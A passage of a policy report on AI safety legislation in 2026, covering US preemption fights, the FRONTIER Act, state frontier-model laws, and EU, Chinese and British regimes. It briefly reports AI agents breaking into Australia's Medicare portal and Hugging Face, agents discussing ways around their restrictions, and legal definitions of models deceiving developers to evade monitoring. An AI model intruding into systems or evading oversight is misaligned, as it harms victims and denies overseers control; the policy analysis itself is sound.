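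Meanwhile, Biden had acted without Congress by issuing an executive order on October 30, 2023. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives presidents some power over industry. The order told the Commerce Department to require developers to report training any model with more than 10²⁶ operations and to share their safety test results. Developers still didn't need approval to release a model. Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, which would have been harder if it had been a law.

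### The fight over state laws

States had begun to write their own AI rules, and in 2025 Congress spent more effort trying to block those rules than writing federal ones. In May, the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of Trump's tax and spending bill.

Republicans chose that bill because the Senate can pass a budget measure with 50 votes instead of the 60 it needs for most legislation. Every provision in such a measure must directly affect the budget, so Cruz, by then chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, turned the ban into a condition on federal money (Texas Tribune, 2025). States that wanted certain funds for AI and broadband would have to agree not to regulate AI.

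The change satisfied the Senate's rules but gave opponents a better argument. The bill set aside $500 million in new money, but advocacy groups warned that states could lose their share of a $42 billion broadband program, according to Axios (2025). Opponents included 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, Inside Privacy reported.

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, negotiated a compromise with Cruz that would have shortened the ban to five years and exempted some laws protecting children and people's likenesses. Advocates argued that the exemptions had a loophole, and she withdrew her support. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban.

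The vote makes senators look more united than they were. The night before, at least four Republicans were on record against the ban, according to Privacy Daily's *State Lawmakers Renew Bipartisan AI Effort After Moratorium Fails in Senate* (2025). With 53 Republican seats and no Democratic support, the ban could get at most 49 votes. Its supporters then had nothing to gain by defending it, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it. The vote shows that senators would not block state rules without replacing them, but not that 99 of them like state regulation.

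Supporters of preemption tried again that autumn with the annual defense bill. It was a natural choice because most successful federal lawmaking on AI since late 2022 has gone through it, as Kraus (2026) points out in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*. On December 2, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said the bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025).

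Trump then signed an executive order against state AI laws on December 11, 2025. In it, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge the laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones. He also threatened to withhold some broadband money from affected states and asked officials to draft a national law. But an executive order can't cancel a state law by itself. That takes a court ruling or an act of Congress, so opponents of the state laws still needed a federal bill.

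### The bills of 2026

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have required large developers to publish safety frameworks and undergo audits. In exchange, it would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours.

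In July, the sponsors introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), with two more members from each party. It would require the largest developers to hire private evaluators licensed by a new official in the Commerce Department, and the commerce secretary could suspend a model in an emergency. Otherwise, developers would still decide whether to release their models, so the bill would not require approval before release.

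The new bill also had different terms for the states. They could not impose new obligations on developers for transparency about catastrophic risks, outside auditing and verification, or incident reporting (Office of Representative Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). The clause is aimed at the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. States could still enforce general laws, protect minors, regulate how people and businesses use AI, and set rules for their own purchases. State attorneys general could also choose to help enforce the federal law.

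The July bill would therefore override fewer state laws than the June draft, but without the draft's three-year limit. Some later news reports still mentioned the limit, but the sponsors' summary gives no end date. *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the bill would restrict states permanently.

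A Senate group made up of Cruz, Majority Leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar was working on a different bill. Their work became urgent in September, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, warned that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. On September 10, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that the Senate bill was the only one with a chance before 2027 and might appear within a week.

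The senators discussed making companies show that they were taking reasonable precautions (Rozen, 2026, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*). The draft would also have let the government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). If enacted, it would have given the federal government something close to the veto that many advocates of an FDA for AI want.

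By September 29, the talks had stalled. Cruz said the committee could not take up the bill before the election because "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement" (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). According to a Newsquawk headline, sources told Punchbowl, a Capitol Hill news outlet, that disagreements with Anthropic had also put the bill on hold. The headline didn't specify whether Anthropic thought the bill was too strict or too weak, so it isn't good evidence that the industry was resisting regulation.

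Other members had narrower proposals. Blumenthal and Hawley wanted a vote on a bill for a testing program in the Energy Department. Hawley called the proposal "pretty modest" in an interview for Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, wanted a "kill switch" in powerful models and new power for the Department of Homeland Security to order shutdowns. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed a kill switch that companies would control. *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that he planned to ask for unanimous consent, which any senator can refuse, because he thought an ordinary AI bill would be "impossible" before the election.

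On November 19, Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. Bills that haven't passed lapse when the new Congress begins in January 2027, so she will probably have to reintroduce it.

### Why preemption divides people who want safety rules

Trahan and Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, both want outside checks on frontier developers. But Carson called the preemption in the June draft a "generational mistake", and his group ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. They disagree mainly about what would happen after a federal law passed.

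Suppose the current state laws reduce the risk of a disaster by 10%, and the federal bill would reduce it by 20% but stop the states from going further. Without the bill, the states might eventually pass stronger laws that reduced the risk by 50%. If the chance that they do so is 50%, leaving the states alone reduces the risk by 30% on average (half of 50% plus half of 10%), so someone who cares only about safety should oppose the bill. If the chance is 20%, the average is only 18%, and the same person should support it. The two choices are equally good when the chance is 25%.

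Two members of Congress can therefore agree completely about the danger of AI and what the bill would do, but vote differently because one expects more from the states than the other does.

They may also disagree about Congress. Trahan has said that her bill should "just be the start", and if Congress strengthened the law later, the states would matter less. Carson thinks that Congress has a poor record on regulating technology and that the states have made up for it. The history since 2023 supports his view of Congress, but it also suggests that a member who rejects an imperfect bill could wait a long time for a better one.

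Another, more practical objection is timing. Americans for Responsible Innovation expects the market for private evaluators to take years to develop, while the states would lose their powers immediately. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would have 180 days just to write the licensing rules for evaluators. Congress could fix this fairly easily by delaying preemption until the first evaluators were working. An end date would also help, because Congress would then have to renew the federal law or return the states' powers.

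Developers have a good reason to want preemption. A model usually goes on sale in every state at once, so the strictest state can set the rule for the whole country. Altman told Cruz at a May 2025 hearing that he found it hard to imagine complying with 50 sets of rules, PBS reported. Developers might accept a stricter federal law in return for a single set of rules, so preemption is the best thing supporters of safety rules can offer them. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, has said she opposes preemption if the federal standard is too weak, which leaves room for a deal on a strong one.

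There is strong evidence that preemption matters. Opponents defeated it twice in 2025, when it came with no safety rules attached, and it was the main complaint about the June draft. Opposition had softened by September, when the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, cited Trahan's work as an example of what his party was doing on AI. But even complete agreement on preemption would not have produced a law, because the president and the Speaker of the House didn't want a law.

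### The president, the Speaker and the 60-vote rule

In September 2026, Trump called the alarm about AI a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Speaker Mike Johnson said that AI companies could "self-regulate". Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) quotes both men. Johnson also signaled that the House would do nothing about AI before a recess that lasted until after the election (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). He controlled which bills reached the House floor, so he could stop a bill without a vote, and Trump could veto any bill that Congress passed.

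Trump's actions have been less consistent than his posts. His administration held back particular models in June and demanded in October that companies report incidents, so he might sign a bill that confirmed powers he already uses. The FRONTIER Act would do this only in part, because federal officials could restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk only through the Act's own procedure, with written findings, time limits and court review. A president who prefers to act without a set procedure has a reason to refuse it even if he takes the risk seriously.

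Senators can block most bills with a filibuster, which extends debate until 60 members vote to end it. This is why Republicans tried to pass their ban through the budget, and why sponsors look for partners in the other party. But the filibuster hasn't directly stopped any of the 2026 safety bills, because none got far enough to be filibustered.

### Committees

Congress has no committee for AI. The Senate Commerce Committee oversees NIST, which houses CAISI, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Primer for Congress* (2025). The 2023 licensing hearing, however, took place in a Judiciary subcommittee. The 2026 bills would have given the main role to three departments (Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security), and several committees could claim a say in the result.

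This slows legislation, but it is a weak explanation for the failure in September. Cruz chaired the right committee and Thune controlled the Senate's schedule, so they could have brought a bill to a vote if they had agreed with enough Democrats on its contents. Cantwell's absence from the talks probably didn't help, since her support would have brought in other Democrats.

Several Democrats want a select committee, a special panel for a single subject. Senator Ruben Gallego asked Senate leaders to create one at the start of the next Congress (Office of Senator Gallego, *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*). *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (Keith, 2026) reported a similar request from Senator Ben Ray Luján on September 29.

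After the November election, the proposal became part of the contest to lead Senate Democrats. Senator John Hickenlooper wrote to the two candidates, Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, asking for a "day-one plan" for regulation and suggesting a select committee with the power and resources to keep up with AI (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). Van Hollen instead proposed a joint House-Senate committee and a larger role for existing committees, according to *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader* (Giella, 2026).

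A special committee could hire technical staff and hold regular public hearings, which would answer Hickok and Rotenberg's complaint about closed meetings. But the existing committees would probably resist giving up their power to write bills. Without that power, the special committee could spend a year studying AI and then hand its findings to the chairmen of those committees, much as Schumer's group did in 2024. Senators could have it start with a bill to make incident reporting mandatory, which would take less study than a bill to create a licensing agency.

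### Money

The AI industry's political spending has grown quickly. OpenAI spent $1.76 million on lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 the year before, according to federal disclosures. In August 2025, investors and technology executives launched Leading the Future, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections, with more than $100 million in commitments, ten times CAISSI's annual budget. Josh Vlasto, one of its founders, said that state AI laws would slow the country "in the race against China", according to Business Ghana's *The race to regulate AI sparks shutdown*.

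Trade groups also supply lawmakers with arguments. The Computer & Communications Industry Association estimated that a ten-year pause on state AI rules would save the federal government $600 billion from 2026 to 2035, according to S&P Global (2025). The savings would come from cheaper government purchases and from higher tax revenue as AI made the economy more productive. The revenue estimate depends on how much state laws would slow AI adoption, which nobody knows. The association's members would also benefit from the pause.

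The industry lost its two biggest fights of 2025, over the moratorium and the defense bill, which makes it hard to blame this money for the lack of a regulator. AI companies also want different things. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. In September, OpenAI's Chris Lehane asked Congress for national safety rules and for "meaningful action over policy perfection". A company risks little by making such a request while Congress is deadlocked, and OpenAI could still oppose the details of any particular bill.

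Money may matter more before a bill nears a vote. If a member never sponsors a strict bill for fear of facing a well-funded opponent in the next election, the voting record won't show it. Lobbying could therefore have had a large effect, but the public evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that preemption or the president's opposition mattered.

### China, and whether the danger is real

Johnson's main argument against slowing AI was that "we will lose our edge to China". That is a serious argument against a long American pause, but a 30-day test would take much less time, and most of the 2026 bills didn't require even that before each release. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* adds that China regulates AI far more strictly than the United States does and has been catching up anyway.

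China's progress under strict rules doesn't prove that rules are harmless, because China might have caught up faster without them. But fear of China can't fully explain the lack of a law, since it leads members of Congress to different conclusions. Hawley, one of the Senate's harshest critics of China, wants the government to test models because he worries about national security.

Disagreement about the danger probably matters more. Johnson considers the industry's warnings of human extinction overstated. Tillis rejected Trump's word "hoax" but wanted the industry to regulate itself first, with Congress perhaps turning some of the industry's rules into law later. Members who think a catastrophe is very unlikely have little reason to accept the burden of review, or to make concessions on preemption to get it. The two disagreements make each other worse, because a bill weak enough to attract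 the doubters won't persuade other members to give up state laws.

### Was Congress right to wait?

The best case for waiting is that a law passed in 2023 would have made developers pay for reviews of models that turned out to be fairly safe, using tests that were still primitive. The 2023 outline named GPT-4 as a model that should require a license, and GPT-4 caused no catastrophe. Even in the summer of 2025, help from the leading models made no clear difference to novices in a biology laboratory. A license would also have been a bigger burden for small companies than for OpenAI or Google, and agencies rarely give up a power once they have it.

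I think much of this is right about licensing.

The argument is much weaker against smaller measures, such as a permanent budget for the testing center or a duty to report serious incidents. These would have helped Congress find out whether AI was dangerous, so they would have been useful either way. The 2024 bill on the AI Safety Institute was such a measure, and it failed despite industry support.

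The evidence was also limited partly because no law required companies to produce it. OpenAI took months to discover or disclose most of its 2026 incidents, so Congress could not consider them during that time.

Waiting is also risky because Congress moves much more slowly than the technology. At the pace METR measured in November 2026, the length of the tasks that models can complete grows about tenfold a year. If Congress starts negotiating only once the evidence is clear, it may pass a law designed for models that are already out of date. The evidence was no longer thin by September 2026, after AI agents had broken into other organizations' computers, but the talks still stalled.

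### What changes in January 2027?

Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November 2026, so in January they will choose the committee chairs and decide which bills get a vote. More than half of voters called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their choice for Congress, according to an exit poll that Hickok and Rotenberg cite. The poll doesn't show that these voters want models tested before release, because some of them were probably thinking about jobs or the electricity that data centers use.

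The new Democratic majority won't be large enough to make law alone. Hickenlooper wrote that Democrats could hold as many as 56 Senate seats. They would then need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes required to end a filibuster, and 11 to reach the 67 required to override a veto if every senator voted. Abolishing the filibuster would not help them enact a bill that Trump opposed, because overriding his veto would still take two-thirds of both chambers.

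Democrats also disagree about what they want. Van Hollen's plan would require independent evaluation of the leading companies and make them liable for the harm they cause. Representative Ro Khanna has called for certifying new models and creating a new federal agency, a proposal closer to an FDA for AI. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who votes with the Democrats, planned a bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development. A new majority could pass a strict bill in the House to make its position clear, or negotiate a milder one that Trump might sign.

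The annual defense bill may be the most promising route, since a president who vetoes it also rejects military programs he wants. Trump vetoed one in December 2020, and Congress overrode him. In 2025, Republicans tried to use the defense bill to block state laws without offering federal safety rules in return. In 2027, Democrats could offer to block some of those laws in exchange for mandatory testing, but they would first have to agree on which ones they were willing to lose.

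## What do the states and other countries require?

California, New York and Illinois require developers of frontier models to publish safety information and report serious incidents, under laws that Congress might override. None of these laws lets an official stop a release because the model is dangerous. The European Union can order a model off its market, though in practice only after release. China requires a government check before a chatbot opens to the public, but the check is mainly for forbidden content. British officials test models for dangerous skills but have no legal power over the companies that make them.

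### How California gave up a ban on dangerous releases

California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similarly severe harm, and required them to be able to shut their models down. The bill had no approval step. Each company would have judged the risk itself, and the state attorney general could have sued a company that judged badly.

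Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. According to Route Fifty's *California, New York could become first states to enact laws* (2025), he objected that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of large systems, and that small models could be "equally or even more dangerous". The second objection is an odd reason for a veto, because it implies that the bill covered too few models.

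On September 29, 2025, a year after the veto, California enacted SB 53 instead. The new law doesn't ban dangerous releases or require developers to be able to shut a model down. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, a July 2025 draft included annual outside audits, with a delay to let the new auditing industry grow. The final law left out the audits.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The law sets no particular standards for what the framework must contain, according to a later analysis for the California Assembly, but developers must describe whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. Each company therefore still decides how much risk is too much, though it can be fined for not following its own framework.

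*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), defends this approach. It argues that a government should first make companies produce evidence, because writing rules too early can lock in policies that don't work, while waiting too long leaves people exposed. AEI also considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

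Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. I think this criticism is fair. The attorney general can sue a company that breaks its promises, but the law doesn't make anyone responsible for checking whether it has.

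### The three state laws compared

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 copy most of California's law. All three define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

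| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is covered** | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Same | Same |
| **What they must publish by release day** | A report on the model, with summaries of risk assessments and of outside evaluators' role | Same | Same |
| **Deadline for reporting a critical incident** | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
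| **Outside audit** | None | None | Every year |
| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| **Starting date** | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| **Can an official stop an unsafe release?** | No | No | No |

Developers can publish the report on a new model when they release the model, so outsiders may have no time to react to bad results before the release. The laws also say that large developers must send the state a confidential summary, normally every three months, of any assessment they make of catastrophic risks from using their own models internally.

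New York and Illinois also have a rule that resembles a license. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the regulator's costs. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, but no safety information. A company that doesn't file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day on top of the fees it owes.

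New York came closer to restricting releases. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred releases that posed certain risks, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported. It also allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first offense and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a milder final version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley. Legislators in two of the largest states have voted to ban dangerous releases, but neither ban has taken effect.

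The final version still creates an office in New York's Department of Financial Services that can write rules, and California has no equivalent. The office could demand more detailed reports without new legislation.

### What an Illinois auditor would check

Illinois goes further than the other two states by requiring an annual outside audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lets the developer choose and pay the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the audit's result.

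The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted documents, although the company can insist that the auditor read them on its premises without taking notes. The auditor then reports whether the company has substantially complied with the law, where it has fallen short and how good its internal controls are. Within 30 days, the company must publish the report with any redactions needed to protect trade secrets or security. State officials can ask for a copy, which the company may also redact.

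A developer with an undemanding framework could still pass the audit. If the framework requires a hacking test before each release but sets no limit on the model's hacking skill, the auditor can check only that the developer ran the test, even if the model broke into company networks. The audit is also annual, so it may take place months after a release.

The Daily Herald reported that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill. Their support suggests that the largest developers don't expect the audits to be a heavy burden.

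### Would these laws have covered the incidents of 2026?

The state laws require companies to report "critical safety incidents", a term defined more narrowly than it sounds. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute, lists four kinds. The first three require a death, an injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

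Nobody was hurt when an OpenAI agent broke into Australia's Medicare statistics portal in June 2026, so the breach would count only if the agent had deceived OpenAI in the way the fourth definition describes. A company could reasonably argue that it hadn't. The agents that used a German wiki to discuss ways around their restrictions fit that definition somewhat better.

If the Medicare breach did count, California's deadline would have fallen on August 27, 15 days after OpenAI's security team recorded it. A 72-hour deadline would have fallen on August 15. OpenAI told the Australian agency on September 10. But the California report would have gone to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which has no duty to warn the victim, and the public would have had to wait for an anonymized annual summary. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say California still needs better reporting of serious incidents,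 among other things.

The whistleblower rules have a similar gap. California and Illinois protect employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger to state or federal authorities, or to certain people inside the company. The rules don't list outside evaluators such as METR. It is unclear whether they would have protected Tomek Korbak, who says OpenAI dismissed him over how he had communicated with METR. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section.

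### The Utah bill

Support for these laws extends beyond Democratic states. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks and cites bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as part of it. Republican legislators wrote the Michigan bill and a similar one in Utah.

The Utah bill, HB 286, used the same computing threshold as California's law. Representative Doug Fiefia, a former Google sales manager, proposed that large developers publish safety plans, report incidents within 15 days and publish child protection plans for popular chatbots. A House committee approved the bill without dissent.

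On February 12, 2026, the White House wrote to the majority leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a Utah AI bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill died in the Senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) credits the White House with helping to stop it. That is plausible, though many bills die in the second chamber without White House opposition.

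Fiefia then defeated a sitting state senator in the June primary, with 69.5% of the vote. Opposing the White House evidently didn't end his career, though the result doesn't prove that Utah's Republicans wanted his AI bill. He could try again to pass it in 2027. According to the summary Representative Trahan released in November, the revised FRONTIER Act would let state laws that are more protective stand.

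### The European Union

The EU's AI Act covers more models than the American state laws. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the state laws' threshold. The European Commission can also add smaller models case by case, according to Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models*.

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold. It must then test the model, including with simulated attacks, and reduce any systemic risks. It must also protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

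In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice that sets out steps for meeting these general duties. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused.

Before a release, a company that follows the code tests the model for four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It compares the results with limits it set in advance, and releases the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. It also sends a report on the model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The company can release the model without waiting for a reply, and in some cases can send the full report up to 15 working days late.

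The AI Office may therefore learn more about a model than California does, but the public may learn less. UC Davis' *How Does Presidential Order on AI Regulation Affect States?* points out that the Act doesn't require developers to publish their safety protocols.

The code also asks for tests by qualified independent evaluators, with two exceptions. A developer can skip them if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the developer has searched for a qualified evaluator for at least 20 working days and failed to find one. The second exception could matter a lot while there are so few evaluators. Without it, though, a shortage of evaluators could hold up releases.

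After release, signatories must keep monitoring the model and report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. The categories of incident are broader than in the American laws. A serious cybersecurity breach counts even if nobody is hurt, and signatories must report it within five days.

The AI Office has much stronger powers than any American regulator of AI. The Act gave it the power to enforce these rules starting on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, run its own tests, hire independent experts and ask for access to a model's source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can tell the developer to reduce the risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

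A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, the maximum would be $300 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which is less than that company's average hourly revenue.

The EU's system differs from drug approval in that a model can stay on the European market until the AI Office finds a reason to act. By then, the developer may have published the weights, which no recall could retrieve.

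### China

China's Interim Measures for generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, require companies to complete a security assessment and file with the government before the public release of any service that could influence public opinion or mobilize people. Officials apply this requirement to chatbots in general.

The company tests its own service or hires someone to do so. It then submits the results, its test questions and a list of blocked keywords to the local branch of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator. Officials can test the service themselves before the national regulator accepts the filing. An app that only connects to a model with an accepted filing can use a simpler registration. The filing is not legally a license, but a company can't lawfully launch a covered service without it, so it works much like approval.

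A technical standard from 2024 describes the tests, and a national standard based on it took effect in November 2025. The 2024 standard lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group covers violations of "core socialist values", such as encouraging people to overthrow the government. The other four cover discrimination, unfair business practices, violations of people's rights, and answers too unreliable for sensitive uses such as medicine.

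The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. In a sample of 1,000, at least 90% of the service's answers must be acceptable. The service must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse. To limit excessive caution, it may refuse no more than 5% of a separate set that it should answer.

These tests would reveal little about catastrophic risk. The standard urges companies to watch for models that deceive people, copy themselves or help make weapons, but none of the tests it requires for the 31 risks checks whether a model can do these things. A model with GPT-6.2 Astra's hacking skills could pass if its answers were polite and politically acceptable. The rules also don't cover research, internal use or services that aren't open to the public in mainland China.

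China's filing requirement can delay a product without keeping many off the market. Baidu presented its Ernie chatbot in March 2023 but could not open it to the general public until the end of August. By the end of 2024, the regulator had accepted filings for 302 services. China has shown that a government can check large numbers of AI services before launch, but its tests are much quicker and simpler than serious tests for dangerous skills.

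### The United Kingdom

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs some of the most demanding tests of dangerous skills, including the simulated company network that both Astra models broke into, but it isn't a regulator. Developers give it access by agreement, and it can't demand access to a model, insist on more time for testing or delay a release.

Developers have reasons to cooperate with AISI. It can draw on Britain's intelligence and security agencies, so a developer gets expert testing that it might struggle to buy. The results can also improve the product. OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that AISI had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and that some had led to fixes.

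However, the developer decides what to do with the findings and usually controls the schedule. AISI finished testing GPT-6.2 Astra four days before its release. If AISI had found something alarming on the last day, it could have warned OpenAI and British ministers, but it could not have made OpenAI delay the release.

### What compliance has shown so far

There is little evidence yet on whether any of the Western laws make AI safer, mostly because the laws are new. New York's and Illinois's laws don't take effect until January 2027, when California's first summary of incidents is also due. By early December 2026, the EU's AI Office had been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models for only four months.

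Large developers publish frameworks and safety reports, but many did so before they had to. California's legislature acknowledged this in SB 53, but argued that some companies' reports were too inconsistent or incomplete. The law probably makes more difference to a company that would otherwise stop publishing than to one that already publishes a long report with every model.

In February 2026, The Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first prominent accusation under SB 53, saying that OpenAI broke its own framework when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as a high cybersecurity risk, and the group argued that the framework required extra safeguards against misbehavior by such a model. OpenAI replied that these safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work on its own for long periods, and said the framework's wording was ambiguous.

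If OpenAI was right about the ambiguity, it benefited from its own unclear drafting. The law lets a company rewrite its framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. A regulator that wrote the standard itself could at least remove this advantage.

The release of GPT-6 Astra in September better illustrates what disclosure can do when a company follows the rules. Customers and senators could read OpenAI's warning that the model was harder to monitor, but the model was already on sale.

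### Which comes nearest to drug approval?

China's system is the closest in form to an FDA for AI, because a company must satisfy officials before the public can use its service. But its tests have little to do with the dangers that lead Americans to ask for such an agency.

The EU comes closest to having a pre-release safety regulator for catastrophic risks. Developers must assess these risks before releasing a model, and officials can remove a model they consider too dangerous. But a developer can send officials its risk report on the day it releases the model. The American drug law of 1938 was stricter because it gave officials time to refuse a new drug before the company could sell it.

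## Which models should be reviewed, and at what point?

Lawmakers who want a mandatory safety review have to decide which models need one and when to review them. They need to be selective because most AI models are too weak to cause a disaster and few people are qualified to test the rest. A review in the last weeks before sale, as the comparison with drugs suggests, might have missed the agents that broke into Hugging Face and Australia's Medicare portal, which were not on sale.

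### Picking out the models

The thresholds in the American state laws and the EU's AI Act are based mainly on the amount of computation used to train a model. Engineers usually estimate this as 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

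Take an invented model with 500 billion parameters and 30 trillion training tokens:

6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁵ operations

A model trained on 30 trillion tokens using 9 × 10²⁵ operations would be at nine times the EU's threshold but below the 10²⁶ operations set in the state laws, so the state laws wouldn't apply. Training it on 34 trillion tokens instead would bring the total to 1.02 × 10²⁶, and the state laws would cover it. The extra tokens would probably not make the model noticeably more dangerous.

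This measure is useful because a developer can calculate it before training starts, and a regulator can check the result against the developer's use of data centers. But in many recent models only some of the parameters are used for each token, and the estimate should count only those. California's law also counts later training by the developer, so the first version of the hypothetical model would cross the threshold after slightly more than 10²⁵ additional operations.

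Lawmakers often add a test of the developer's size, such as annual revenue above $500 million. Revenue shows whether a company can afford a review, but not whether its model is dangerous. A startup with $5 billion from investors and no customers could train a frontier model and still count as small.

### Why computation thresholds go out of date

The cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year, according to *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a September summary of work by the research group Epoch AI. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 75% on a test of PhD-level science at about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for about 0.04 cents a question.

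TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) points out that these are the costs of running a model, not of training one, so they don't prove that models below a training threshold are catching up with those above it. But part of the fall in costs probably comes from smaller models that match larger ones, and smaller models usually take less computation to train. If the training computation needed for some hacking skill fell threefold a year, a skill that took 2 × 10²⁶ operations today would take about 7 × 10²⁵ next year, and the state laws might not cover a model with that skill.

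Lowering the computing-power threshold every year would catch that model, along with many harmless ones. The list of models to review would grow even if the threshold stayed fixed, because companies keep buying more computing power and ordinary models eventually pass a level that only frontier models once reached.

Lower running costs also let people get more out of a model after training. $1,000 paid for about 3,300 of those science questions at o3's price, and pays for 2.5 million at Luna's. A user can use the savings to run a model for longer, or to run many copies and keep the best result. If the same trend held for hacking, GPT-6.2 Astra's $168 attack on the British test network would cost about $13 a year later. The trend may not hold there, because Epoch's benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games.

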